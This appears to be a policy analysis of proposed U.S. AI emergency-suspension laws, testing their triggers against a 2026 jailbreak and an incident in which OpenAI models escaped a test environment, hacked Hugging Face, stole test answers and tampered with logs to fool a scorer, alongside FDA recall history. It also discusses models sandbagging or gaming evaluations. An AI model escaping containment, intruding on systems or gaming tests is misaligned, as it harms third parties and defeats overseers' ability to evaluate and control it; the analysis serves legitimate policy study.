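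Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company wants (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Some ideas in Amodei's September essay on pacing were still too new to include. Mowshowitz answers that a company circulating a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept, and that they may treat it as a starting point for compromise. The framework also described several options, including emergency measures that would take effect before a court ruled, but the bill keeps only those most protective of developers.

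### Whether a judge can decide in time

Supporters of executive discretion object that a judge would be too slow. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator has up to 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, and Commerce must then prepare a detailed case and persuade the court. 陈 compares this process to squeezing the government's power through a long, narrow pipe. An attacker could do a great deal of damage before the court rules.

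American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. But a judge who must decide every technical question from scratch and weigh the harm to the developer may hesitate to do so on short notice with incomplete evidence. Anthropic recognized this problem in its framework, which mentions both fast-tracked lawsuits and provisional measures. A provisional measure that ends unless a court upholds it within a few days would avoid most of the delay while keeping most of the protection of court review.

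The objection about expertise is harder to answer. A judge who gives no deference must choose between the government's experts and the company's on questions such as whether a jailbreak could unlock a model's full hacking ability. The company will usually know the model better and have more people to explain it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court can overturn a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The judge asks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, and a non-specialist can assess that quite well. But a carefully written finding could pass that test and still turn out to be wrong.

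Either approach would work better if the government published beforehand how it measures dangerous abilities. The judge could then concentrate on whether officials had run the test properly and whether the result justified the order. A court could also appoint its own technical expert. Neither step would help much with a danger that no existing test could measure.

### A bar that officials may never reach

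Safety advocates fear that Anthropic's draft sets a standard that no case could meet. The News International notes that the draft's figures are high and that the law would regulate Anthropic, which wrote them. 陈 adds that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident has reached those figures.

The numbers are a weak basis for this objection. They closely follow California's existing AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act, which many of the same critics prefer, uses them too. Both texts also let the government act before 50 people are hurt. Officials must show a foreseeable risk of harm on that scale, so a near miss could be enough. The absence of such a disaster so far is therefore little evidence of how often officials could have shown that one was likely.

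The stronger version of the objection is that the government can rarely show before a disaster that one is imminent, particularly when an attacker would have to take several further steps. If Commerce must prove this to a judge who gives its evaluators no special weight, it may not try. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act on a preliminary judgement and gather evidence while the order is in force. Two laws with the same numbers could therefore lead to very different decisions.

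Supporters of mandatory triggers also object that both bills allow officials to act when the test is met but don't require them to. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed verifier to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours "for consideration of an emergency order". It doesn't require the Secretary to reply, or to explain a decision to leave the model running. Requiring a written answer to each referral within a few days would give Congress a record of inaction as well as action, and would still leave the decision to the Secretary.

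Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment. But it objects that developers would still make the first decision to release a risky model, using their own estimate of whether the benefits outweighed the danger. The emergency power would apply only after that decision, when shutting the model down would already be more expensive.

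## Whether the proposed triggers would fire in the right cases

Two events in the summer of 2026 make a good test of the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft bill, though neither was law at the time. The first was the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. The second came in July, when OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

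The Kill Switch Act might not have covered Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days and had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If the Act's revenue test applies to each system separately, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not have restricted it. If the test counts all of Anthropic's large models, the Secretary would still have had to find that one of the four listed kinds of incident had occurred.

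Three of the proposed triggers clearly had not been met. Fable 5 did not resist a shutdown. Nobody has shown that the jailbreak killed anyone or cost anyone money, and Anthropic wrote on June 12 that it knew of no worrying jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. The model hid nothing from a monitor, since it answered what Amazon's researchers asked.

The remaining kind is a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A jailbroken model normally pursues its user's goal. A determined Secretary could argue that Fable 5 still qualifies, because Anthropic never wanted it to write exploit code and the U.S. House of Representatives text gives the example of a system that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context". But that reading would make almost any serious jailbreak of any model a loss of control.

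Even under that reading, the trigger would not have fired, because the bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. Amazon's researchers were looking for weaknesses, using code with known and planted flaws. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos, the other possible reason for the June order, would not have qualified either, because the bill does not cover the wrong people gaining access to a model.

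If criminals had used the same prompts to cause $100 million in damage, the Secretary could have acted, because the entry on deaths and damage covers any conduct the developer did not intend. The Act therefore lets the Secretary respond to a jailbreak only after it has led to a disaster.

Anthropic's draft covers harm that has not happened yet, so the jailbreak comes closer to meeting it. Cyberattacks are one of the three causes it lists, and the danger was arguably foreseeable because Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak. It is harder to say whether the risk was imminent and whether it was a risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

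Whether the triggers would have fired depends on whose account is right. If the technique only exposed a few minor flaws that other models could also find, a judge would not expect it to cause a billion dollars of damage. If it gave users access to the full abilities of Mythos, as officials said, an attack on that scale was plausible, and several companies already knew about the technique. The Commerce Department would have had to prove this to a judge who owed it no deference. Amazon's paper, as Moussouris describes it, would not have been enough evidence, but the National Security Agency's assessment might have been.

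If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, both texts would correctly leave the model running. If the officials are right, the jailbreak was a serious danger that would not have triggered the Kill Switch Act, while the draft would have let them try to prove their case.

Anthropic may change its proposed thresholds. According to Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, wrote that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and that they must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Cimino also wrote that the draft does not replace export controls, which seems to conflict with Stanciuc's description of it as barring every other official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, Lutnick could have sent the same letter even if the draft had been in force.

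### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the test in an isolated environment and reduced the models' refusals to see the most they could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to find the test answers. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes the aim as cheating on the evaluation.

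The models took some internal data and four private code repositories and also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected the activity on its servers and stopped it. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, which it says it never meant to release.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the prototype, because the Act applies to companies that make a system available to others and OpenAI had not done so with the prototype. The Secretary could more easily have acted on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, although the same doubt about the previous year's revenue would apply.

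The break-in is otherwise close to what the clause on loss of control describes. One of the bill's examples is a system that alters safety restrictions without permission, but the definition refers to unintended goals and does not mention unintended methods. OpenAI wanted its models to do well on the test and describes them as "hyperfocused" on that, so a company lawyer could argue that they pursued the intended goal by the wrong means. This argument is fairly weak, since OpenAI wanted the models to solve the problems and they looked for the answers instead, but better drafting would rule it out.

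The clause on concealment might also apply. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs while trying to get the test's scorer to accept their cheating. A court would have to decide whether a scorer counts as a monitoring mechanism.

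The models' break-in at Hugging Face would not set off a trigger if the bill's exclusion for testing applies. In a technical report, OpenAI (2026) places the events "during internal cybersecurity evaluations". The Secretary's best argument would be that the bill defines red-teaming as requiring a controlled environment, and nobody was controlling the environment once the models were inside the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI could answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a phrase it neither defines nor limits to controlled environments, and that the break-in was part of the models' attempt to complete the evaluation. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

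The sponsors clearly want the Act to cover cases like this one. Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But the posted draft predates OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters probably were not thinking of this kind of escape when they wrote the exclusion. A judge who reads statutes strictly would also give little weight to what a sponsor said afterwards.

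The gap is likely to matter again. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Companies test their newest models before anyone else uses them, sometimes with weaker safeguards, so many of the first escapes will probably happen in tests.

Testing deserves some protection because a company that risked a shutdown whenever a model misbehaved in the laboratory might run fewer tests, or easier ones. Congress could keep that protection but end it as soon as a test affects a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. The EU AI Act's exemption is narrower. It covers research and testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Even under that wording, it would be arguable whether the exemption applied here,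 because OpenAI had not planned to test its models on real companies.

Anthropic's draft does cover the cause of the danger, since it names both cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. But stealing test answers does not threaten 50 people or $1 billion, the scale the draft requires, so Commerce would have had to show that the same models were about to do something far worse. That became harder once OpenAI deactivated the prototype and tightened its controls. According to Hashim, the draft has separate provisions on containment failure, so OpenAI could have faced consequences without a suspension.

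| Test | Fable 5 jailbreak | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| **Kill Switch Act:** resisted a shutdown | No | No public sign of it |
| At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No | None reported |
| Hid something from a monitor | No | Arguable |
| Loss of control | Only on a very broad reading | Probably |
| Happened outside structured testing | No | Disputed |
| **Could the Secretary act?** | **No** | **Uncertain** |
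| **Anthropic's draft:** one of three named causes | Yes, a cyberattack | Yes, a cyberattack and evasion of control |
| More than $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured | Only if officials are right about the jailbreak | Only if the models could soon have done much worse |
| Foreseeable and imminent | Foreseeable, but imminence is disputed | Weak once the prototype was off |
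| **Would a court block the model?** | **Probably not on the public evidence** | **Probably not** |

Even if a trigger had clearly covered the break-in, the Secretary would have needed to choose the measure carefully. OpenAI ran the test without safeguards that it uses in its public products. The failure was in OpenAI's testing, so suspending GPT-5.6 Sol for customers would have hurt them without fixing it. It would have made more sense to order OpenAI to stop similar tests until it had repaired its containment.

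### Why incident thresholds act late

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted two and a half days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Under the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI would have had another 15 days to report the incident, so the Secretary might have heard from the company about three weeks after the first problematic behaviour.

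A threshold based on financial losses adds more delay because someone has to total them. After a break-in, much of the cost is staff time spent checking and rebuilding systems, and the victims may not know the total for months. Officials must also show that the model caused the damage, which would be difficult if the attacker used several models or used one for only part of the work.

Near misses do not meet a threshold of this kind. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network, copies a file and leaves. If it had switched off the ventilators instead, the Secretary could have acted, even though the model's ability and the failure of its safeguards would have been the same. The break-in at Hugging Face was a near miss. The models broke in to get test answers, and models with the same access and a different aim could have done much more damage. Mowshowitz cites the incident as an example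 of why Anthropic's thresholds are too high.

The Kill Switch Act's clauses on loss of control and concealment partly solve this, because neither requires any harm, but the exclusion for testing removes some of the most useful cases. The EU AI Act's reporting rule has a similar problem. Providers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that this duty depends on how one reads the definition of that term. OpenAI did not report another incident, involving the software library service RubyGems, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

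A near miss is a good reason to find out what went wrong, but often not enough reason to shut down a model. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. A law could make every near miss trigger an investigation, which would not affect users, and let officials restrict the model if the investigators find a remaining danger.

### Whether tests can measure a dangerous ability

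Capability thresholds avoid the delay because officials can test a model before it harms anyone. One test of hacking ability uses a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to take over. The UK's AI Security Institute has compared recent models on such ranges, and OpenAI cites the institute's evaluation as showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, multi-step cyber operations.

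Legislators could base a trigger on such a test, for example "takes over a hardened company network without human help". This trigger would be close to the danger that worried officials in June, and anyone with access to the model and the range could repeat the test. A developer fighting a suspension could object that a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, where staff might notice an intruder. But OpenAI concluded from the July break-in that the abilities such tests measure also work against real systems, which weakens that objection.

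Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may also reduce its safeguards, as OpenAI did in July. The result measures what the model could do for someone who stole it or completely bypassed its protections, which may be much more than it would do for an ordinary customer. A trigger based only on such a test could take a well-protected model away from everyone, so officials would need to test the safeguards too. Cimino similarly describes the aim of Anthropic's draft as blocking a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards".

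Tests of safeguards can miss problems too. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch, but within days of the launch Amazon's researchers found a prompting technique that alarmed officials.

Tests also go out of date quickly. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, and that length has been doubling in a matter of months. Once models outperform the people they are compared with, human performance no longer marks the top of the scale, and evaluators have to build longer and more expensive tasks. A threshold that separated dangerous models from ordinary ones when Congress wrote it may soon cover every new model.

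*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the areas without agreed evaluation methods. Loss of control is probably the hardest to test, because evaluators need to know what a model would do as well as what it can do. Without an agreed method, officials might have to rely on the assessment of the developer, who has an interest in a reassuring result.

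Models can distort the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model that performs badly on purpose would stay under a capability threshold, while one that cheats may get a high score on a skill it lacks. OpenAI's agents cheated in July by breaking into another company, which is alarming in its own right.

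The Kill Switch Act handles concealed capabilities badly. It lists concealment as a covered incident but excludes structured tests, where evaluators would mostly look for it. Regulators can detect concealment more reliably by disguising tests as ordinary work, running several different ones, and comparing the results with what the model does for customers.

The available hacking tests are probably good enough to support a short restriction while officials check the safeguards, but they are a weak basis for a mandatory shutdown because a model's score can depend on how evaluators set up the test. For loss of control, a test score alone would be a poor reason to act or to assume that a model is safe.

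### Compute thresholds and more efficient training

Lawmakers often use the amount of computation in training to decide which models a law covers. *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic's framework uses a tenth of that, according to 陈. A company can estimate the amount before training starts, and it does not depend on how the model behaves in a test. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommends adding capability evaluations.

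The FRONTIER Act's computation threshold becomes a worse filter as developers learn to train models with less computation. Suppose that training a model with a certain hacking ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today, and that training efficiency doubles every year. In two years, a developer could produce the same ability with 10²⁶ operations. The Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the new model would fall just outside it despite being as dangerous as the old one.

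JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and gets powerful abilities with a fraction of the computation. The FRONTIER Act counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an earlier model toward its computation threshold, so companies cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. But a distilled model is usually a separate model, so on a natural reading, the computation used to train the first model would not count toward the distilled model's total.

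Another problem with the Kill Switch Act is that it measures computation in dollars. As cloud computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so increasingly powerful models could fall below the threshold unless the Secretary lowers it in the annual updates. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also expects that dangerous models may come to need less computation, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make more sense. A capability threshold could cover those models, but regulators would have to test smaller models to find out whether the law applied to them, an expense that a compute threshold avoids.

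### The marginal-risk test

Restricting a dangerous model can still achieve very little. The marginal-risk test compares the danger with the model available to the danger without it, given everything else an attacker could use. Maldonado would apply this test before every restriction on a closed American model. She argues that if other systems can do what Fable 5 did, the order did not improve security and pushed users towards models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off.

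To apply the test, officials would name the ability that worries them, run the same evaluation on the best alternatives, and estimate how long the restricted model's lead would last. They would then ask what defenders could do in that time. A restriction makes the most sense when the model is well ahead of the alternatives. If attackers needed six months to get a comparable open-weight model, companies could use that time to repair their software.

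The answer depends heavily on how officials define the ability. In June, Anthropic and the administration reached opposite conclusions partly because the company compared models on the flaws in Amazon's report, while an official compared their overall hacking abilities. A law that uses the test would need to specify which comparison to use.

The comparison should also include defenders' needs. Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to respond to the July break-in, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). That suggests defenders would still have some tools if American models were restricted. It also suggests that models Washington cannot withdraw already have useful security skills, and attackers can download the same models.

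Opponents of the test can reply that it would excuse every model. If three companies have models that can help an attacker to the same degree, restricting any one of them would achieve almost nothing while the other two remain available, so each company passes the test by pointing to its rivals. Restricting all three might prevent an attack, but an official who considers them one at a time would restrict none. The same thing can happen over time if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. No single release adds much risk, but after ten releases the total increase may be large. The test even rewards a company for releasing quickly after a rival, since by then the ability is no longer new.

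This objection is strong against comparing a model with every other model on the market, but weaker against Maldonado's version, which counts only open-weight and foreign systems. A government can restrict several American hosted models at once, so the fact that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 was a reason to look at both. The result for Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was much better evidence that the order would achieve little. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for information available elsewhere is narrower still, because it does not count other foundation models, even those that no American official can withdraw.

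Even under Maldonado's version of the test, open-weight models will probably match most of today's hosted models eventually, and the case for restricting those hosted models will then be weak. Until then, the test should measure how long a restriction would delay attackers and how many it would stop. A restriction may stop less skilled attackers who depend on a hosted model, but a skilled group can run an open-weight model on rented hardware. Officials could also compare each new model with those available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier, so that they notice when small increases add up to a large one.

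## Speed: how drug, device and food recall law handles urgent danger

A trigger that fires in the right cases is of little use if the restriction comes too late. Governments have restricted too few AI models to show which design works fastest, but American regulators have been taking drugs, medical devices and food off the market for decades, sometimes at their own discretion and sometimes because a fixed rule required it.

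### Voluntary recalls and the powers behind them

Most drug recalls in the United States are voluntary. A company takes a product back after it finds a defect or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) points one out. FDA has no general power to order drug recalls. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2009 and 2010 to let it order recalls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products*. Congress passed the food-safety bill, and in 2018 it also let FDA order recalls of controlled substances such as opioids. For other drugs, FDA must either get the company's agreement or suspend or withdraw the drug's approval.

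Companies have a reason to agree to stop selling a drug. *US postmarketed drug removals* explains that a manufacturer that does so generally keeps its approval and can bring the drug back fairly easily, unless FDA finds that it stopped for reasons of safety or effectiveness. If FDA withdraws the approval, the manufacturer has to apply again.

When a company refuses, officials have five main powers, all in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. In the table, "the Secretary" means the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

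| Power | Legal test | Who decides | When the company is heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a drug's approval, section 355(e) | "Imminent hazard to the public health" | The Secretary, who may not delegate the decision | At an expedited hearing after the suspension |
| Device recall, section 360h(e) | Reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | The Secretary, who must act after making this finding | Within 10 days of an order to stop distribution, and before any recall |
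| Food recall, section 350l | Reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or otherwise adulterated, or breaks allergen-labelling rules, and will cause serious harm or death | The Secretary or the head of FDA | Within 2 days of an order to stop distribution, and before any recall |
| Controlled-substance recall, section 360bbb-8d | Reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | The Secretary or a senior FDA official | In a consultation before the order to stop distribution, and a hearing within 10 days after it |
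| Temporary scheduling of a drug, section 811(h) | "Imminent hazard to the public safety" | The Attorney General | After 30 days' notice, with a hearing only if the government proposes a permanent ban |

The device power is the only one of the five that obliges officials to act. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, the Secretary "shall" order a company to stop distributing a device that will probably cause serious harm. But the duty begins only when the Secretary finds that such harm is probable, so an official who wants to wait can delay the finding. Drafters of a mandatory AI trigger would need to tie the duty to something officials do not control, such as a test result or the vote of an outside panel.

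In urgent cases involving drugs, devices, food or controlled substances, officials can stop sales first and hold the hearing afterwards. They must first give a food company a chance to recall the product itself, but the U.S. Code lets the Secretary set the deadline. For controlled substances, the U.S. Code requires a consultation first but sets no minimum length for it. However, FDA must offer a hearing before suspending a device's approval, and then has 60 days to move towards permanent withdrawal.

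Temporary scheduling, which the government uses to ban new street drugs, is slow for an emergency power. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires the Attorney General to publish a notice and wait 30 days before imposing a ban. The ban then lasts two years, with a possible one-year extension, and no court can review the order, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. However, the Supreme Court held in 1991 that people prosecuted under such a ban can still challenge it in their defence. In August 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration gave notice that it would ban the active compounds in kratom, a plant that some people take for pain or opioid withdrawal. It dropped the plan in October after protests from users and members of Congress. The waiting period gave opponents a chance to be heard, but it would have been a serious weakness if the danger had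 been as urgent as the agency believed.

### Phenformin

In 1977 the government used its power to suspend a drug's approval for the first time. Phenformin was a pill for adult diabetics that could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. The judge who heard a challenge to the suspension, Corcoran, in *Memorandum and Order*, set out the main dates:

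- In October 1976, FDA's scientific advisers unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market.
- On April 22, 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned for an emergency suspension.
- On May 6, FDA began the ordinary process of withdrawing approval, with hearings due to start in October.
- On May 13, FDA held a public hearing on the petition.
- On June 27 and July 18, the head of FDA sent the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare an analysis of the risks and options.
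- On July 25, the Secretary suspended the approval.
- On October 23, general sales were to end.

The Secretary issued the order 94 days after the petition and allowed another 90 days for doctors to move their patients to other treatments. He also arranged for a small number of patients who needed phenformin to keep getting it. The doctors and patients who sued objected to both arrangements, but Corcoran thought them "eminently reasonable" and refused to block the order.

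FDA's drug bureau estimated that phenformin would kill between 4 and 60 patients a month. At that rate, it could have killed between 12 and 180 patients during the 90 days of continued sales, though probably fewer because doctors were switching patients to other drugs. It could have killed between 36 and 540 in the nine months between the advisers' vote and the order. The emergency power was slow, but it saved time because the ordinary process would have taken another 6 to 12 months.

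Corcoran also rejected the plaintiffs' "crisis" reading, under which officials could not call a hazard imminent if they had known about it for months. It was enough that serious harm was substantially likely before ordinary proceedings could finish. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Imminent hazard to the public health* similarly allows officials to find an imminent hazard before the feared injury occurs. Anthropic's draft bill also requires an "imminent" risk. If a court read the word as Corcoran did, the Commerce Department would not have to show that an attack was about to happen, and the draft's test would be easier to meet than its critics fear.

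The Secretary considered how severe and how likely the harm would be while ordinary proceedings continued, and whether the drug would probably lose its approval. He also considered the risk of taking patients off it suddenly and whether some other measure would protect the public. An official deciding whether to suspend an AI model could consider nearly the same factors, except that the people at risk from a sudden withdrawal would be hospitals and network defenders rather than patients taking a drug.

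### Almost fifty years with little use

Phenformin appears to be the only drug whose approval a Secretary has suspended as an imminent hazard. In the mid-1980s the Health Research Group asked Secretary Margaret Heckler to ban phenylbutazone, an anti-inflammatory drug. She refused and asked for stronger labels instead, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. FDA had concluded the drug was not an imminent hazard.

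Officials who have the power to act immediately will not necessarily decide quickly or find grounds to act. In 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana asked whether FDA could take immediate action on the rules for dispensing mifepristone, an abortion drug. FDA's *Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026) pointed to the imminent-hazard power. FDA's *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026), filed in October, reported that the agency was still studying the drug's safety by comparing two groups of about 100,000 women each, and expected to finish by March 2027.

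*Vaccine Suspension* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the FDA may become more willing to use such powers. In August 2025 the agency suspended the licence of Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine, under a related power over biological products.

Officials almost never use their power to suspend dangerous drugs, and it is hard to know why. Companies may withdraw the drugs when officials threaten suspension, making an order unnecessary. Or dangerous drugs may stay on sale because only one busy cabinet member can sign the order. FDA's record on food somewhat supports the first explanation.

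### The first mandatory food recall

FDA gained the power to order food recalls in January 2011 but issued its first recall order only in April 2018. It had begun the process twice before, over pet treats and a dietary supplement. Both companies recalled their products after FDA notified them, according to Food Safety News' *FDA flexes muscles, mandates recall of kratom for Salmonella*.

The company that refused was Triangle Pharmanaturals of Las Vegas, which sold powdered kratom. Two samples collected by Oregon's health authorities and four collected by FDA tested positive for salmonella. Kratom products had been linked to an outbreak that had sickened at least 87 people in 35 states, although the strains in Triangle's products did not match those in the outbreak. The company denied FDA investigators access to its records, and its employees would not discuss the findings.

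On March 30, 2018, FDA formally invited Triangle to recall the products. The next day it ordered the company to stop distributing them and offered a hearing, but Triangle did not reply in time. FDA issued the recall order on April 2, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Issues First-Ever Mandatory Recall Order for Kratom Products* (2018).

Officials therefore took three days to go through a formal warning, an order to stop sales, the offer of a hearing and a recall order. This is good evidence that a bounded power can work quickly, although FDA had already spent time collecting samples and trying to persuade the company, and Triangle never contested the order. Demanding a hearing could have delayed the recall, because the statute sets no deadline for the decision after a hearing, but it could not have delayed the order to stop sales.

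### Vioxx

*Pharmacovigilance in perspective* recounts that Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 for arthritis, acute pain and other conditions. In March 2000 Merck received the results of a large trial in which patients taking Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that the difference therefore did not show Vioxx was harmful. In April 2002 FDA approved a label with information about the heart risk, and the drug stayed on sale.

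In September 2004 a second trial, which compared Vioxx with a placebo, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug. Naproxen could not explain that result. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide about a week after learning of it, without an order from FDA.

About four and a half years passed between the first trial result and Vioxx's withdrawal, and most of that time was spent deciding what the evidence meant. A rule requiring FDA to suspend any drug that doubled the rate of heart attacks in a controlled trial would have taken Vioxx off the market in 2000. But it would also have removed a safe drug if the trial compared it with one that protects the heart, which is what Merck believed had happened in the first trial. Requiring a comparison with a placebo would have prevented that mistake, but Vioxx would then have stayed on sale until somebody ran a placebo-controlled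 trial.

Five years on the market is not unusually long for a drug of this kind. *Human Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells as a Screening Platform* looked at eight drugs that manufacturers or regulators had withdrawn for damaging the heart or blood vessels. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 16 years, with a range of 3 to 42. Those figures include the years before anyone noticed the harm, so they are a poor measure of how quickly regulators decided.

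Officials with discretion can at least deal with the most dangerous products first. DePeau-Wilson's *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes how FDA acted swiftly against phenylpropanolamine, a decongestant, after researchers linked it to strokes. Its replacement, phenylephrine, was apparently harmless but did not work very well. Two researchers challenged the evidence for the standard dose in 2007, but FDA did not announce plans to remove the drug from the approved list until 2024.

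### The Delaney clause

The clearest mandatory trigger in this field is the Delaney clause of 1958, which bars the FDA from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Officials may not consider how small the risk is or how useful the additive might be. Congress applied the same rule to colourings in 1960.

The clause can produce very fast decisions. In October 1969 officials learned that rats fed a mixture of the artificial sweeteners cyclamate and saccharin had developed bladder tumours. Within about a week, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare announced a ban on cyclamate, which made up most of the mixture.

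In March 1977, a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that had eaten saccharin, and FDA promptly announced that it would ban saccharin too. With cyclamate gone, saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener left on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. In November, Congress suspended the ban for 18 months and required a warning label instead, then repeatedly extended the suspension. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose through a process in rats that does not apply to people, and in 2000 Congress dropped the warning label.

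Congress was probably right about saccharin, but its decision supports the worry that legislators will set aside a mandatory trigger when enough people depend on the product. Congress did not resist the phenformin order in this way. That order allowed time to switch and made exceptions for patients who needed the drug.

A mandatory rule can also be very slow if it has no deadline. In 1990 FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics because it caused thyroid tumours in male rats, and said it would end the dye's use in food too. It did not revoke the food approval until January 2025, after consumer groups petitioned it in 2022. Food companies then got until January 2027 to comply, and makers of swallowed drugs until January 2028. FDA said the dye did not cause cancer in people in the way it did in rats, and that it was acting because the clause required it to. Officials had little reason to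 hurry because they did not believe the dye was dangerous to people, and the clause set no deadline. The banking triggers of 1991, by contrast, had deadlines of 45 and 90 days.

Much the same thing happened with DES, a hormone that farmers gave cattle to make them grow. After tests found traces of it in treated animals, FDA withdrew approval for DES feed mixes in August 1972. But it saw "no evidence of a public health hazard" and let manufacturers sell their stocks until December, according to OpenJurist's *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*. FDA had also refused the manufacturers a hearing. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 1974 for that reason, which delayed FDA's final ban on DES in livestock until 1979.

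### Noticing, deciding and carrying out

Elapsed times depend heavily on when the count starts. In the table, the count starts with a telephone call for Fable 5, with a trial result for Vioxx, and for kratom with a formal notice that followed weeks of investigation.

| Case | Type of decision | From warning to decision | From decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | Executive discretion | About a day after Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary | Less than five hours |
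| Triangle's kratom, 2018 | Bounded power | Three days from formal notice to recall order | FDA had ordered sales to stop two days before the recall order |
| Phenformin, 1977 | Bounded power | 94 days after the petition, nine months after the advisers' vote | 90 days |
| Vioxx, 2004 | Voluntary withdrawal | Four and a half years after the first trial, about a week after the second | Immediate end to sales |
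| Cyclamate, 1969 | Mandatory trigger | About a week | Several months |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Mandatory trigger | Days | Never, because Congress intervened |
| Red No. 3, 2025 | Mandatory trigger | About 35 years after the ban in cosmetics | Two years for food, three for drugs |

Mandatory triggers have led to both a decision within days and a delay of 35 years, so a fixed rule does not guarantee speed. It helps to consider separately how long officials need to notice a danger, decide what to do and carry out the decision.

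A trigger does little to help anyone notice a danger, and an incident threshold can even delay detection. FDA learned about phenformin from hospitals and other countries, and about Triangle's kratom from laboratory tests. Duties to test products and report problems would speed up detection, and legislators can impose them with or without a trigger.

Triggers save the most time at the decision stage. If the law had required a suspension once FDA's advisers voted unanimously, phenformin could have come off the market up to nine months sooner. The time saved also depends on how clear the evidence is. Nobody disputed that Triangle's samples contained salmonella, but Merck disputed what the first Vioxx trial meant, and a trigger would have settled that dispute only by excluding one side's interpretation from the decision.

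How quickly a decision can be carried out depends more on preparation than on how officials reached it. Diabetics needed time to change drugs, and food companies needed time to replace a dye. A law can shorten this stage by requiring companies to prepare. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would make them build shutdown controls.

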